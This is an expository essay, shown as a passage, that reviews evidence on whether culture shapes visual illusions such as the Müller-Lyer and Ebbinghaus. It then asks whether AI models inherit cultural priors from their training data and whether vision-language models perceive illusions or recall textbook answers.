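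Henrich and colleagues object that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and the study did not establish how long the children had been able to see earlier in life.

Amir and Firestone answer the first with a calculation. Suppose that none of the children had the illusion and each picked a line at random, as if by tossing a coin. The chance that all nine would pick the line with tails is

(1/2)⁹ = 1/512 ≈ 0.002

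The true chance is even lower because each child completed several trials. Scientific American reports that the children could also say the lines were equal, which would make nine matching answers less likely still.

The calculation rules out luck, but it does not show that every such child has the illusion. If one child in four lacked it, a team that tested nine would still find it in all nine about 7.5% of the time. This uncertainty gives little support to the cultural byproduct hypothesis, which predicts that none of the children should have the illusion.

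On the second objection, Amir and Firestone agree that choosing a line is a crude measure, which cannot show whether the illusion was 5% or 25%. But their argument depends only on whether there was an illusion, and the measure can show that.

The most important objection is that the children may have learned from earlier vision. They came from rural areas where no specialist had examined them at birth, but their parents had noticed the blindness in the first months of life, and later examinations were consistent with cataracts present from birth. Before surgery, some of the children could tell light from dark or see a hand moving close to their face. It is hard to imagine anyone learning the geometry of rooms from so little vision, and the sighted villagers in Segall's survey had seen far more. Heller's study also weakens the objection, because people who had never seen light experienced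 the illusion, although only by touch.

Another possible weakness is that patients from the same project have trouble dividing a scene into separate objects after surgery. A child who could not separate the central line from its fins might choose the figure that was longer overall, which would give the same answers as the illusion. However, one family of theories holds that the illusion works in roughly this way in everyone, because the visual system averages over the whole figure and cannot fully ignore the fins. If that is right, the children's difficulty is an extreme form of the normal mechanism, which does not require experience of corners.

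An older case suggests the opposite. Gregory studied a man who had been blind since infancy and gained his sight about fifty years later, and found that the illusions were largely absent. Gregory said this observation first gave him the idea for his theory. One man whose visual system had gone unused for half a century is weaker evidence than nine children who all gave the same result, but the case is a reminder that sight gained late differs from a newborn's sight.

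*Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that the illusion is stronger in children born with poor vision than in those with healthy eyes, and that it weakens with age in both groups. In Segall's data, the illusion was also stronger in children than in adults. If people acquired the illusion from their surroundings, it should grow stronger during childhood.

*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* describes two children tested four to six days after operations on both eyes. They were more susceptible to illusions of length, including the Müller-Lyer, than to illusions of size such as the Ebbinghaus. Two children are too few to settle the question, but the Ebbinghaus is also the illusion for which the Himba evidence is best, and its effect grows with age in British children. The Müller-Lyer and the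 Ebbinghaus may depend on experience to different degrees.

### The old surveys, looked at again

Segall and colleagues found large differences between peoples, which seem to count against the illusion being innate. But Amir and Firestone went back to the original reports and found the evidence much messier than later summaries suggest.

Rivers published his results before statisticians had developed the usual tests of significance, but his tables contain enough detail to run those tests now. Of 15 possible comparisons between his groups, five were significant, and most of those involved two different versions of his instrument. One of the more reliable differences was in India, where the forest-dwelling Urális and Sholagas had a stronger illusion than the Todas, who herded animals and lived in houses shaped like half-barrels. None of these groups lived among much carpentry, so carpentry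 is a poor explanation for the difference.

Amir and Firestone emphasize that the Urális and Sholagas also scored higher than the English, but that difference was not among the five significant ones. The Murray Islanders' weaker illusion was significant, including in the comparison with English people who used the same version of the instrument. Rivers's data therefore contradict the theory less sharply than his averages suggest, and one of his reliable results supports it.

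Later studies also disagreed with one another. Studies of the Inuit of Baffin Island, the Temne of Sierra Leone and communities in Zambia supported a link between the illusion and carpentered surroundings. A 1970 study in South Africa found the reverse among the Xhosa. Rural Xhosa saw a stronger illusion than urban Xhosa and did not differ from white South Africans.

In the 1966 survey, the three groups with the weakest illusion were the San, the Bété farmers of Ivory Coast and a mixed group of labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg. Segall and colleagues had expected only the San to be among them, and they said so in a section on inconsistencies that later writers rarely mention.

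Most of the supposedly uncarpentered peoples also lived in rectangular houses. By the survey's own count, the Zulu and the San were the only two samples that lived in round ones. Amir and Firestone's quotations from the site descriptions make the problem easy to see:

| Group | Housing, as the survey described it | Illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evanston | highly carpentered city | strongest |
| Zulu | mostly round huts, up to a quarter of houses roughly rectangular | slightly above average |
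| Ijaw (Niger Delta) | nearly perfectly rectangular | below average |
| Bété | rectangular, with rectangular doors and windows | very weak |
| San | semicircular windbreaks | almost none |

Segall and colleagues wanted to know how much carpentry each group had, but they had no numerical measure of it. At each site, one person filled in a questionnaire about the landscape, houses and tools, and judged how far the group had adopted European and American ways. Segall and colleagues called the resulting estimates crude. Because each site had only one rater, nobody could check whether a second person would have ranked the sites in the same order.

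The Zulu score depends on which people the researchers counted. They left out participants who always chose the same side, switched sides every time, or chose the line with tails on every drawing. In some groups these rules removed more than half of the participants. Someone who picks the line with tails even when the other is plainly much longer may well have misunderstood the task, so the last rule makes sense, but it also removes everyone with the highest possible illusion score. With all participants included, the Zulu scored closer to the Western groups, despite their round huts.

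Language and expectations could also have distorted the results. Several fieldworkers who relied on interpreters were unsure what participants had heard. One admitted that after testing 10 or 20 people he had strong expectations about the right answer and felt an urge to ask anyone who gave a different one to think again. Amir and Firestone argue that such problems would produce the pattern the survey found, with a consistent illusion where researchers and participants shared a language and inconsistent results elsewhere.

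This argument is convincing as a reason not to use the survey as evidence for the carpentry theory. It gives weaker support to the claim that all peoples have the illusion to the same degree, because real differences with some other cause could produce the same inconsistent results. The San result in particular fits the carpentry theory, and doubts about translation do not show what a better test would have found.

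### What the replies defend

Henrich and colleagues have partly retreated from the strongest version of their claim. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, they grant that the newly sighted children may well have had some illusion before any experience. Their point, they write, is that the strength of some illusions varies, "not that all illusions are produced only by experience". But the main text still describes Kalahari hunter-gatherers as not seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion at all.

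Ivan Kroupin, who co-wrote that paper, also led the most direct reply to Amir and Firestone so far. For that reply, Kroupin and colleagues tested other figures in Namibia, such as the café wall, instead of defending Segall's results. None of the evidence about guppies and cataracts in the Müller-Lyer debate shows whether the café wall illusion varies between peoples.

Amir and Firestone extend their argument to several other figures. Guppies that had to swim through holes preferred larger ones, and surrounding circles could fool them, as in the Ebbinghaus illusion. Howe and Purves found matching patterns in natural scenes for this illusion too, and a version of it works by touch. The Ponzo illusion works with objects on an open field, with no converging lines drawn. But Amir and Firestone don't examine the café wall closely, so the two sides are partly arguing about different illusions.

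The two sides often answer different questions, even about the same picture. Amir and Firestone accept that exposure to a town may have strengthened the Ebbinghaus illusion in some Himba results, though they doubt that it did. They reply that the remote villagers still had the illusion, which refutes the claim that culture creates it but is compatible with the claim that culture only adjusts its strength.

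### Noticing the background

Another line of research compares people in East Asia with people in North America and Europe. The usual theory is that Westerners concentrate on the main object in a scene, while East Asians take in more of the whole. In 2006 the psychologists Masuda and Nisbett showed American and Japanese participants scenes such as a truck on a city street. Participants had to report a change in either the main object or the background as soon as they noticed it. The Japanese noticed background changes faster than the Americans did, and the Americans noticed changes in the main object faster than changes in the background.

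Differences in where people look could produce an effect like this, even if everyone saw a given line or circle as the same size. A person looking at the truck will be slow to notice that a sign behind it has disappeared.

Evidence for the effect is mixed. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* repeated three well-known experiments with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan. It found little evidence of robust differences in noticing changes, judging lengths or favouring the whole over the parts. *Not so different after all?* compared how German and Chinese young adults remembered objects paired with scenes, and also found no cultural difference. But when the same participants chose a pen, the Germans preferred the rare colour and the Chinese the common one, so the two groups' similar memory results probably weren't due to their having become alike in everything.

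Anjie Cao, Michael Frank and colleagues ran a broader check with large online samples of adults, reported in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*. Some tasks involved perception, such as judging circles in the Ebbinghaus figure or finding differences between two images. In others, people explained a criminal's motives, picked a sticker, or drew themselves and their friends as circles. According to Amir and Firestone, most of the expected differences did not appear, and two tasks showed the opposite of the usual pattern.

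Scientific American reports no strong difference between Chinese and American participants on the Ebbinghaus illusion, but the two groups differed when they described a picture they had just seen. Shown a red bicycle on a bright lawn, Chinese participants tended to give more detail about the grass, and Americans more about the bicycle. Frank says the tasks that showed differences tended to involve "linguistic descriptions and slow, effortful reasoning processes".

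These results fit Amir and Firestone's view well, but the Ebbinghaus result does not contradict the Himba studies. Online participants in China and the United States all have the screens, pictures and print that Bremner and colleagues suspect of strengthening the illusion, so comparing the two groups mainly tests whether national traditions affect it.

The difference in descriptions also needs careful interpretation, because participants studied each picture briefly and then described it from memory. They may have noticed different things, remembered different things, or learned different habits about what to mention first. Research with children suggests that habits of description matter. *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children* used a task in which people watch animated scenes and describe them. The task reliably separates North American and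 East Asian adults, but Canadian and Japanese children who did it on their own did not differ at any age.

Children do differ by culture on other tasks. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive diversity in context*, tested 240 American and Chinese children aged 3 to 12 and found differences in three of four tasks, which covered reasoning, visual attention and social cognition. The Canadian and Japanese study suggests that the memory and language demands of the scene task may hide a difference that easier tasks reveal.

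### Letters that only readers see

Writing is a clearer example of culture affecting what people see, because nobody is born knowing an alphabet. When an experimenter replaces the middle of a word with meaningless striped patches, as in w##t, and shows it at a distance, readers often seem to see real letters there. This effect, called illusory letters, also occurs with Arabic words, but only for people who know Arabic.

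Amir and Firestone consider this an especially strong candidate for a true cultural byproduct. To test how much of a reader's knowledge was involved, Firestone then put the damaged words into a sentence in which a woman "w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot". Anyone who understands the sentence can work out that the words should be "went" and "wart", but readers rather sheepishly reported that she "west to the doctor for a west on her foot".

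Readers' long experience of which letters commonly occur together seems to have affected what they saw, but their understanding of the sentence did not. So Fodor's claim that beliefs don't affect vision and the claim that culture shapes vision can both be true, if culture works through years of practice.

Amir and Firestone call illusory letters a marginal exception to the rule that vision resists culture. They also take a narrow view of what would count against that rule. Henrich and colleagues point to short-sightedness, which is almost absent among hunter-gatherers and affects nearly a quarter of people in the industrialised world. Amir and Firestone reply that short-sightedness changes the image that reaches the visual system, not how the system processes it. They think differences in attention may be more interesting but are not usually evidence that culture has changed visual processing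 itself.

### Where the two views really part

Both sides can accept that people inherit some tendency towards the Müller-Lyer illusion, and that people from different places may notice or describe different parts of a scene. They disagree about whether experience also changes how long a line or how big a circle looks.

For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the evidence favours Amir and Firestone. The illusion appears without carpentry and even without sight, and the old survey is too unreliable to show that houses change its strength. The evidence on the Ebbinghaus illusion is less settled. The Himba judged the size of circles more accurately than the British did, and Bremner and colleagues found that this gap emerges during childhood. The result is hard to explain as a habit of description, since participants only had to point to the larger circle.

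Attention could still explain the gap, although Bremner and colleagues favour a difference in perception itself. An experimenter could test this by giving both groups a second task that requires attention to the outer circles, such as reporting whether one has changed colour. If the gap then disappears, town life has mainly taught people where to attend. If the Himba still judge the central circles more accurately, experience has probably changed how size itself looks.

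## How the argument runs from people to AI models

If people learn to expect rectangles from years among doors and tables, a model trained mostly on pictures of such places might develop the same bias. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* makes this link, counting machines among the research "participants" exposed mostly to surroundings full of right angles. For a machine, "surroundings" here means its training images.

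Extended to text as well as pictures, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When input is unclear, priors settle how a person or model reads it.
2. Experience shapes some of these priors.
3. A model's experience is its corpus.
4. Corpora over-represent some cultures.
5. So models carry those cultures' priors.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, at least as a description of behaviour. Amir and Firestone reject premise 2 for the Müller-Lyer illusion, but not for the letters that only readers see. Some critics of premise 3 think that models mostly repeat what others have written, and would call a corpus a record of other people's experience. Others trace defaults to post-training, and would say that the corpus is only part of what shapes a model.

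Premise 4 is easier to defend, at least for text. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that almost half the world's people had no internet access in 2023, and adds that English dominates language technology. But some researchers could accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on different data grow more alike as they get larger.

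The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Premise 2 covers only some priors, and the experience that shapes a prior may be the same everywhere.

### Where a prior comes from

A model's prior can come from its architecture, from regularities that all data share, or from regularities peculiar to some data. Only regularities peculiar to some data can produce a cultural default. To see why, treat what a corpus teaches as an average over the cultures in it:

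p(feature in corpus) = the sum, over all cultures, of (culture's share of corpus) × p(feature | culture)

Over-representing a culture in a dataset changes the average only where cultures differ. If 80% of the texts about emergency numbers are American and give 911, and 20% are British and give 999, then 911 accounts for 80% of the mentions. With the shares reversed, it would account for 20%. But if a line with arrow tails comes from the longer object 70% of the time in each country's photographs, the average is 70% whatever share of the photographs each country supplies.

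Howe and Purves found the Müller-Lyer pattern in scans of fields, and it was no stronger near buildings, which suggests that it is one of the regularities all data share. A model could therefore learn the illusion entirely from photographs without learning anything specific to cities, and the prior it learned would not be cultural.

The effects of architecture are harder to separate from those of shared regularities. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychology experiments on neural networks, takes the illusion's presence in fish as a sign that it comes from the architecture of the visual system and not from the training environment. It also mentions a report that VGG-19, an image-recognition network, roughly shows the illusion. But fish live among natural scenes too, and VGG-19 learned from photographs, so either architecture or shared regularities could explain both results. *Illusions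 in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible reasons why networks trained only to recognise objects sometimes respond to illusions as people do, including the training photographs and the networks' design.

Comparing peoples cannot separate the effects of genes from those of experience that everyone shares. In a study of how the Himba recognise shapes, Lescroart, Biederman and colleagues (2010) contrast two explanations for people's sensitivity to simple parts such as cylinders. The first is that people grow up among manufactured objects. The second is that genes, early experience of the long contours found in every natural scene, or both are enough. If the Himba matched city dwellers, that would count against the first explanation, but it would not show whether genes, early experience or both were responsible. An experimenter can investigate further with a neural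 network by testing it before training, or by training it on images without the relevant regularity.

One model can also learn both regularities that are shared across its data and regularities specific to part of it. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, created pairs of languages that had the same rules for abstract structure but different rules for turning that structure into symbols. When they trained networks on both languages, a sentence and its translation produced similar internal patterns in the middle layers and less similar ones near the input and output. By analogy, models might share the concept of an emergency number but attach different digits to it depending on their training corpus.

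### The corpus as an upbringing

Atari and colleagues make the best-known case that a model absorbs a culture from its training text, much as a child absorbs one from the people around it. They put questions from the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Answers from the United States and Uruguay were closest to the model's, and those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries).

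The model resembled people in WEIRD societies in how it grouped things, as well as in its opinions. Atari and colleagues gave it sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely than others to choose by category. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This result especially supports the idea of an upbringing, because few texts state a preference for grouping by category. The model probably learned this tendency from many examples, much as people do.

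Atari and colleagues sum up their finding as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they call training data only the most likely cause, and their correlations can't show whether it is. The model's resemblance to a country's people correlated more strongly with national income per person (0.85) than with internet use (0.69), although internet use seems the better guide to how much a population contributes to the corpus. The model also resembles Uruguayans, which is surprising if it mainly reflects the people who wrote its training data, since a country of about 3.5 million people can't have written much of the web. Perhaps Americans and Uruguayans share many values, or perhaps post-training changed the model's answers.

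On two of the survey's 20 main dimensions of variation, the model was an outlier compared with all the human populations. People usually grow up to resemble those who raised them, but a model trained on writing from many countries and then adjusted by a company need not resemble any group of people.

### Convergence on a shared world

Huh and colleagues think that models are converging because their data come from the same world. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. They found the nearest neighbours of each picture in the image model and of its caption in the language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared:

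alignment = the average, over all pairs, of (number of shared neighbours) / (number of neighbours counted)

If two lists of 10 neighbours share three, the score for that pair is 0.3. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those in vision models.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best of them, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. In their most striking example, language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them, and so did a method based on which colours occur near each other in photographs. People don't need a particular upbringing to learn that orange is closer to red than to blue.

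If this is right, large models trained on different corpora should learn similar priors about the things all cultures share, but their cultural defaults would not necessarily disappear. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. In the earlier example, a small model might give 911 a probability of 95%, while a larger one might come closer to the corpus figure of 80%. Neither figure would be right for everyone, because emergency numbers differ between countries.

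Later tests have made even the convergence on shared structure look more limited. The highest alignment in the original study was only 0.16 out of 1. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. The alignment between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. A small collection may contain few cars, so both models match a picture of a car to the same ones. In a large collection, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but not fine detail.

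Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found that some similarity scores rise when networks get wider or have more layers to compare, even if their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how high the scores still were. After the correction, the trend towards a similar overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove a real trend, and that the fall Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from comparing items at shorter distances. They consider convergence of the overall layout an open question.

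For culture, the more important problem is what models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on whatever structure generates their observations. If every company trains on much the same English-language web pages, their models could agree for that reason. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found some support for this. Three of the four models it tested grouped words on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different on the page, as we would expect if models had mainly learned which words appear together.

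Some agreement between models may not come from data at all. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a standard similarity score and found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). So a default isn't necessarily universal just because several models share it. For example, Qwen, a Chinese model, usually guessed that an unidentified user was American, but this default doesn't reflect a fact about the world that every model would inevitably learn.

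### Repeating what people reported

A model may instead have learned people's descriptions but not their way of seeing. The Müller-Lyer figure appears in many textbooks beside a sentence explaining that the two lines are equal in length. A model that has learned to connect the figure with that sentence can answer correctly, or describe the illusion, without comparing the lines.

Yang and colleagues describe two arcs drawn to resemble a well-known illusion of length, except that the lower arc really was longer. GPT-4o and Qwen still treated the difference as an illusion. The models probably recognised the type of picture and produced the usual comment on it.

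This idea also applies to ordinary pictures. Koepke and colleagues point out that one image has many valid descriptions, so whoever writes a caption has to choose what to mention. Americans tended to say more than Chinese participants about the red bicycle and less about the lawn. A model trained on American captions could learn the same emphasis even if it processed the lawn well.

The human evidence makes it a serious possibility that models inherit cultural habits of description, since cultural differences showed up more in people's descriptions than in their judgments of size. Models could then have cultural defaults even if Amir and Firestone are right that culture hardly affects vision. In that case, Premise 2 would only need to be that experience shapes what people choose to write down.

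### Where the comparison breaks down

A person usually has only one upbringing, but a model is trained on writing by people from many places, and a prompt can select among them. Someone who grew up in Evanston can't decide to see the Coffer pattern as if they had grown up in a Himba village, but a model that gives 911 as the emergency number by default may give 999 if the user mentions London. In that case, the default shows which country's number the model gives when the prompt names no place, but little about which other numbers it learned. A prior that affects how a vision encoder groups edges might be much harder to change with a prompt, because in models like LLaVA the encoder processes the image separately from the text.

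Children also spend hours looking at things nobody would think to record, such as floors, walls and the backs of chairs, while a model mostly gets pictures that someone chose to take and share. A corpus can therefore misrepresent even the culture that supplies most of it. Adding photographs of Himba villages might not supply a villager's experience either, if visitors took and captioned the pictures.

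Post-training has no close human counterpart. School and manners also teach people which answers others approve of, but neither adjusts an adult's brain using ratings from strangers. Atari and colleagues note that societies disagree about what counts as harmful or offensive, so it matters whose feedback a company uses. They also warn that removing harmful content could make a model less like real people, who sometimes write hateful things. A default that appears only after post-training would be evidence against premise 3, even if it happened to match the culture that dominates the corpus.

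### What each reading predicts

Researchers could test these explanations by changing pictures and captions separately. They would collect one set of photographs of cities and another of villages with round houses, then have city dwellers and villagers each caption both sets in the same language. They would train the same vision-language network from scratch on each of the four combinations, leaving out all text about illusions and skipping post-training. Then they would show each network the Coffer pattern and ask which shapes the pattern contains.

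| Change | Corpus as upbringing | Convergence | Repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| City photographs replace village ones, captions by the same group | more rectangles | little change in large networks | little change |
| City dwellers' captions replace villagers', same photographs | less change than from new photographs | little change in large networks | more rectangles |

Convergence needs large networks and varied data, so a difference between small networks would not refute it. Huh and colleagues would expect the difference to shrink as the networks grew and each set of photographs covered more of the world.

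When a model answers in words, captions have an extra chance to influence the answer. *MindSet* suggests a way to avoid this for the Müller-Lyer figure. Researchers train a simple program, called a decoder, to estimate a line's length from the network's internal numbers, using pictures in which the fins are scattered away from the line. Then they put the fins back and check whether the decoder's estimates shift in the direction of the human illusion. If models only repeat people's reports of the illusion, the estimates should not shift consistently. If they have learned the pattern that Howe and Purves found, the estimates should shift whether the training photographs came from cities or villages. A larger shift after training on city photographs would favour the carpentered-world hypothesis, at least for networks.

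To test defaults in text, researchers could vary the American share of a training corpus and ask the resulting models about household voltage. If a corpus works like an upbringing, 120 volts should become a more likely answer as the American share grows, and even stories that mention kitchens but never voltage should contribute. Under convergence, larger models should match the proportions in the corpus more closely. If models repeat reports, the number of explicit statements should matter most. Americans rarely tell each other their voltage, so a few thousand travel guides that mention 230 volts could outweigh many more stories set in American homes.

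## Whether vision-language models see illusions or recall them

A famous illusion is a poor test of a model's vision. Textbooks explain that the two Müller-Lyer lines are the same length and that people usually see one as longer, so a model can repeat either answer without comparing the lines.

One way to separate vision from recall is to change the picture so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, did this with ten well-known figures. He drew Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of plainly different lengths, a grid with real grey blobs where people usually imagine them, and an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit. He calls these pictures illusion-illusions because they only resemble illusions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models among the eight he tested, treated most of the pictures as real illusions. When he began the question with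 "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of the pictures.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked both how each figure actually is and how it appears. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions. The most common human answers were both correct for 62.5%, because people often misjudged the actual colours.

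The researchers then made fakes, such as an Ebbinghaus figure in which the circle that looks larger really is larger. They checked GPT-4o's answers on the fakes that matched the illusions it had got right. It was right about both how the figure looks and how it really is only 14% of the time. In 81% of cases it was right about how the figure looks but wrong about how it is, typically answering that the circles only looked different. The most common human answers were right for every fake.

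Recall explains GPT-4o's errors well, but Claude 3.5's are harder to explain this way. Claude 3.5 got both answers right for none of its fakes, and for only 12% after the researchers removed the inducers, which are the surrounding circles and other parts that cause the illusions. Without inducers, a picture has much less in it that could trigger recall of a famous figure. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that models may simply tend to call two similar shapes the same.

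### Changed figures with the surroundings left in place

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VI-Probe, a larger test of this kind that covers 27 illusions and 15 models. The textbook answer, for example that two circles are the same size, is correct for the standard figures but wrong for the changed ones, where the circles really differ. The team made both kinds of figure with and without inducers. They also asked every question in two opposite forms, whether the circles are the same and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

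| Model | Standard figure | Changed figure | Standard, no inducers | Changed, no inducers | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

The last column compares how much a model's score changes between standard and changed figures when inducers are present and when they are absent:

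R = (size of the change with inducers) / (size of the change without inducers)

GPT-5's score fell by 87.27 points with inducers and by 44.31 without them, so R is 1.97. Sun and colleagues conclude that its memory of the illusions overrode what was in the picture. They say memory and perception compete in Claude Opus 4.1, whose R is close to 1, and they think the Qwen models' main problem is weak vision. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same yes-or-no answer to both forms of a question almost half the time, so its score partly measures how well it handles the wording.

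R is less informative than the averages. With inducers present, all 15 models averaged below 50% across standard and changed figures. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the textbook answer would do better, averaging 50% by scoring 100% on standard figures and 0% on changed ones. Sun and colleagues take Claude Haiku 4.5's nearly equal scores as a sign that it relied on the picture, but a model that picked one answer at random and always gave it would have scored about the same. GPT-5 averaged 74% without inducers, so it could often compare the shapes when they appeared alone.

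Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore what they knew and judge only from the picture. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's score on changed figures from 2% to 66%, which the team takes as evidence that the model could see the differences all along. However, its score on standard figures fell from 98% to 14%, so its average fell from 50% to 40%. The instruction seems to have replaced one habitual answer with another. GPT-5 may also have interpreted the request to rely on "direct visual perception" as a question about how the shapes look. A person asked that question would also answer that two equal circles are different.

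Removing the inducers by hand helps much more. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition based on the same problem, which used Claude Opus 4.6. On a small sample of the test pictures, the model scored 63% without help and 98% with it. For circles, their software cut out the two targets, mirrored one and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size showed up as a ring around the edge. On the full test of 630 pictures, the system got 99% of standard figures right and 82% of changed ones.

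Some of this improvement came from other parts of the method. Zha and colleagues took a majority vote of five answers, and their prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure supplied the textbook answer by telling the model to call the lines equal unless the difference was dramatic.

### Twenty-five illusions drawn afresh

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and mostly asked them how figures look. Each model ran with and without thinking, a setting that lets it reason before it answers. A program drew 25 illusions from scratch in varied colours, sizes and positions, so the models could not have seen these exact pictures in training.

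Each illusion came in three versions, with four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 images across all the illusions. The normal version showed the illusion. The reversed version swapped the inducers. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the arrowheads and arrow tails changed places, so the other line should look longer. The control version had no working inducers, so people should see it as it is.

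Watanabe combined every image with eight kinds of instruction. The neutral one simply asks which line looks longer. Another warns the model not to let appearances fool it, and another asks which line is actually longer. Three others tell the model that the figure is an illusion, what kind it is, or what it is called. One states the truth, that the lines are equal, and asks which looks longer even so. The last makes a false claim, that the line which should look shorter is slightly longer, and asks the same question. He wrote each instruction in three wordings and repeated every request 16 times:

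300 images × 8 instructions × 3 wordings × 16 repeats = 115,200 answers

The four combinations of model and thinking setting therefore gave 460,800 answers.

Counting illusion answers is not enough, because "even so, which looks longer?" pushes a model to pick a line. It might just pick the top one. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure, D, from the normal and reversed images together:

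D = (answers naming the illusion side) / (answers naming either side)

Suppose the top line should look longer in 100 normal images and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. A model that always picks the top line gives the illusion answer 100 times and the opposite answer 100 times, so D is 0.5. A model that follows the inducers picks the top line in the normal images and the bottom line in the reversed ones, so D is 1. A fixed preference for one side cancels out because reversing the figure switches which line should look longer.

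The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture seems to move, and reversing the figure does not change the expected answer. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. If a model answers yes to the movement question for 95% of the illusions and 95% of the controls, the result is zero.

### Asking what is there and asking how it looks

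| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance after the prompt states the truth | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 14 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 16 |

The models rarely gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked for the physical fact, but usually did when he asked about appearance. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced illusion answers. Stating the truth first or naming the illusion did not, just as knowing the truth does not remove the illusion for people.

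Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven if D is reliably above 0.5 or, for yes-or-no questions, if illusion answers are reliably more common on illusions than on controls. Sonnet with thinking met this standard on 16 of the 25 illusions after the prompt had stated the truth. When Sonnet named a side on the two-sided figures, it named the illusion side 85% of the time overall and every time on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Haiku without thinking also gave many illusion answers, but its D was 0.55, so its choices of side hardly depended on the inducers.

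The false claim provided a further check. On the controls, Sonnet mostly named the side that the claim described as larger. On the illusions, its choices usually followed the inducers instead, so the picture could outweigh a claim that Sonnet otherwise tended to go along with. The check works less well for Haiku without thinking, which tended to contradict the claim even on the controls, perhaps because "even so" acted as a hint.

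The results were different for five figures. The Fraser spiral is a set of separate circles that look like one continuous spiral because of a twisted pattern along them. Watanabe's control had no twist, but the models still called it a spiral almost every time. They also said that versions of two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, moved or shimmered, even though these versions don't produce the illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which destroys the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in at least 90% of cases.

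The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, is a still picture whose rings seem to turn. This apparent motion depends on the order of the light and dark patches. In all four settings, the models described the control as rotating too. But Sonnet with thinking gave the right direction in 99% of its answers to the neutral question, and its answer switched when the figure was reversed. Haiku gave the same direction for both versions, so Watanabe counts this figure as a failure only for Haiku.

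Sonnet's success here should be interpreted with caution. Yang and colleagues note that researchers attribute the human effect partly to tiny involuntary eye movements, which a model processing a single still picture does not make. Sonnet may have learned which order of patches goes with which reported direction. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models answered. But Watanabe and others reported in 2018 that networks trained for prediction had reproduced illusory motion, so the effect may not require eye movements.

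### How much the reversed figures rule out

Reversing a figure shows whether a model's answer depends on the arrangement in the picture, but not whether the model represents one line as longer. A model could locate the arrow tails, recall that lines with tails look longer, and name that line, which would give a D of 1 on any number of new drawings. Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot separate a human-like effect from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

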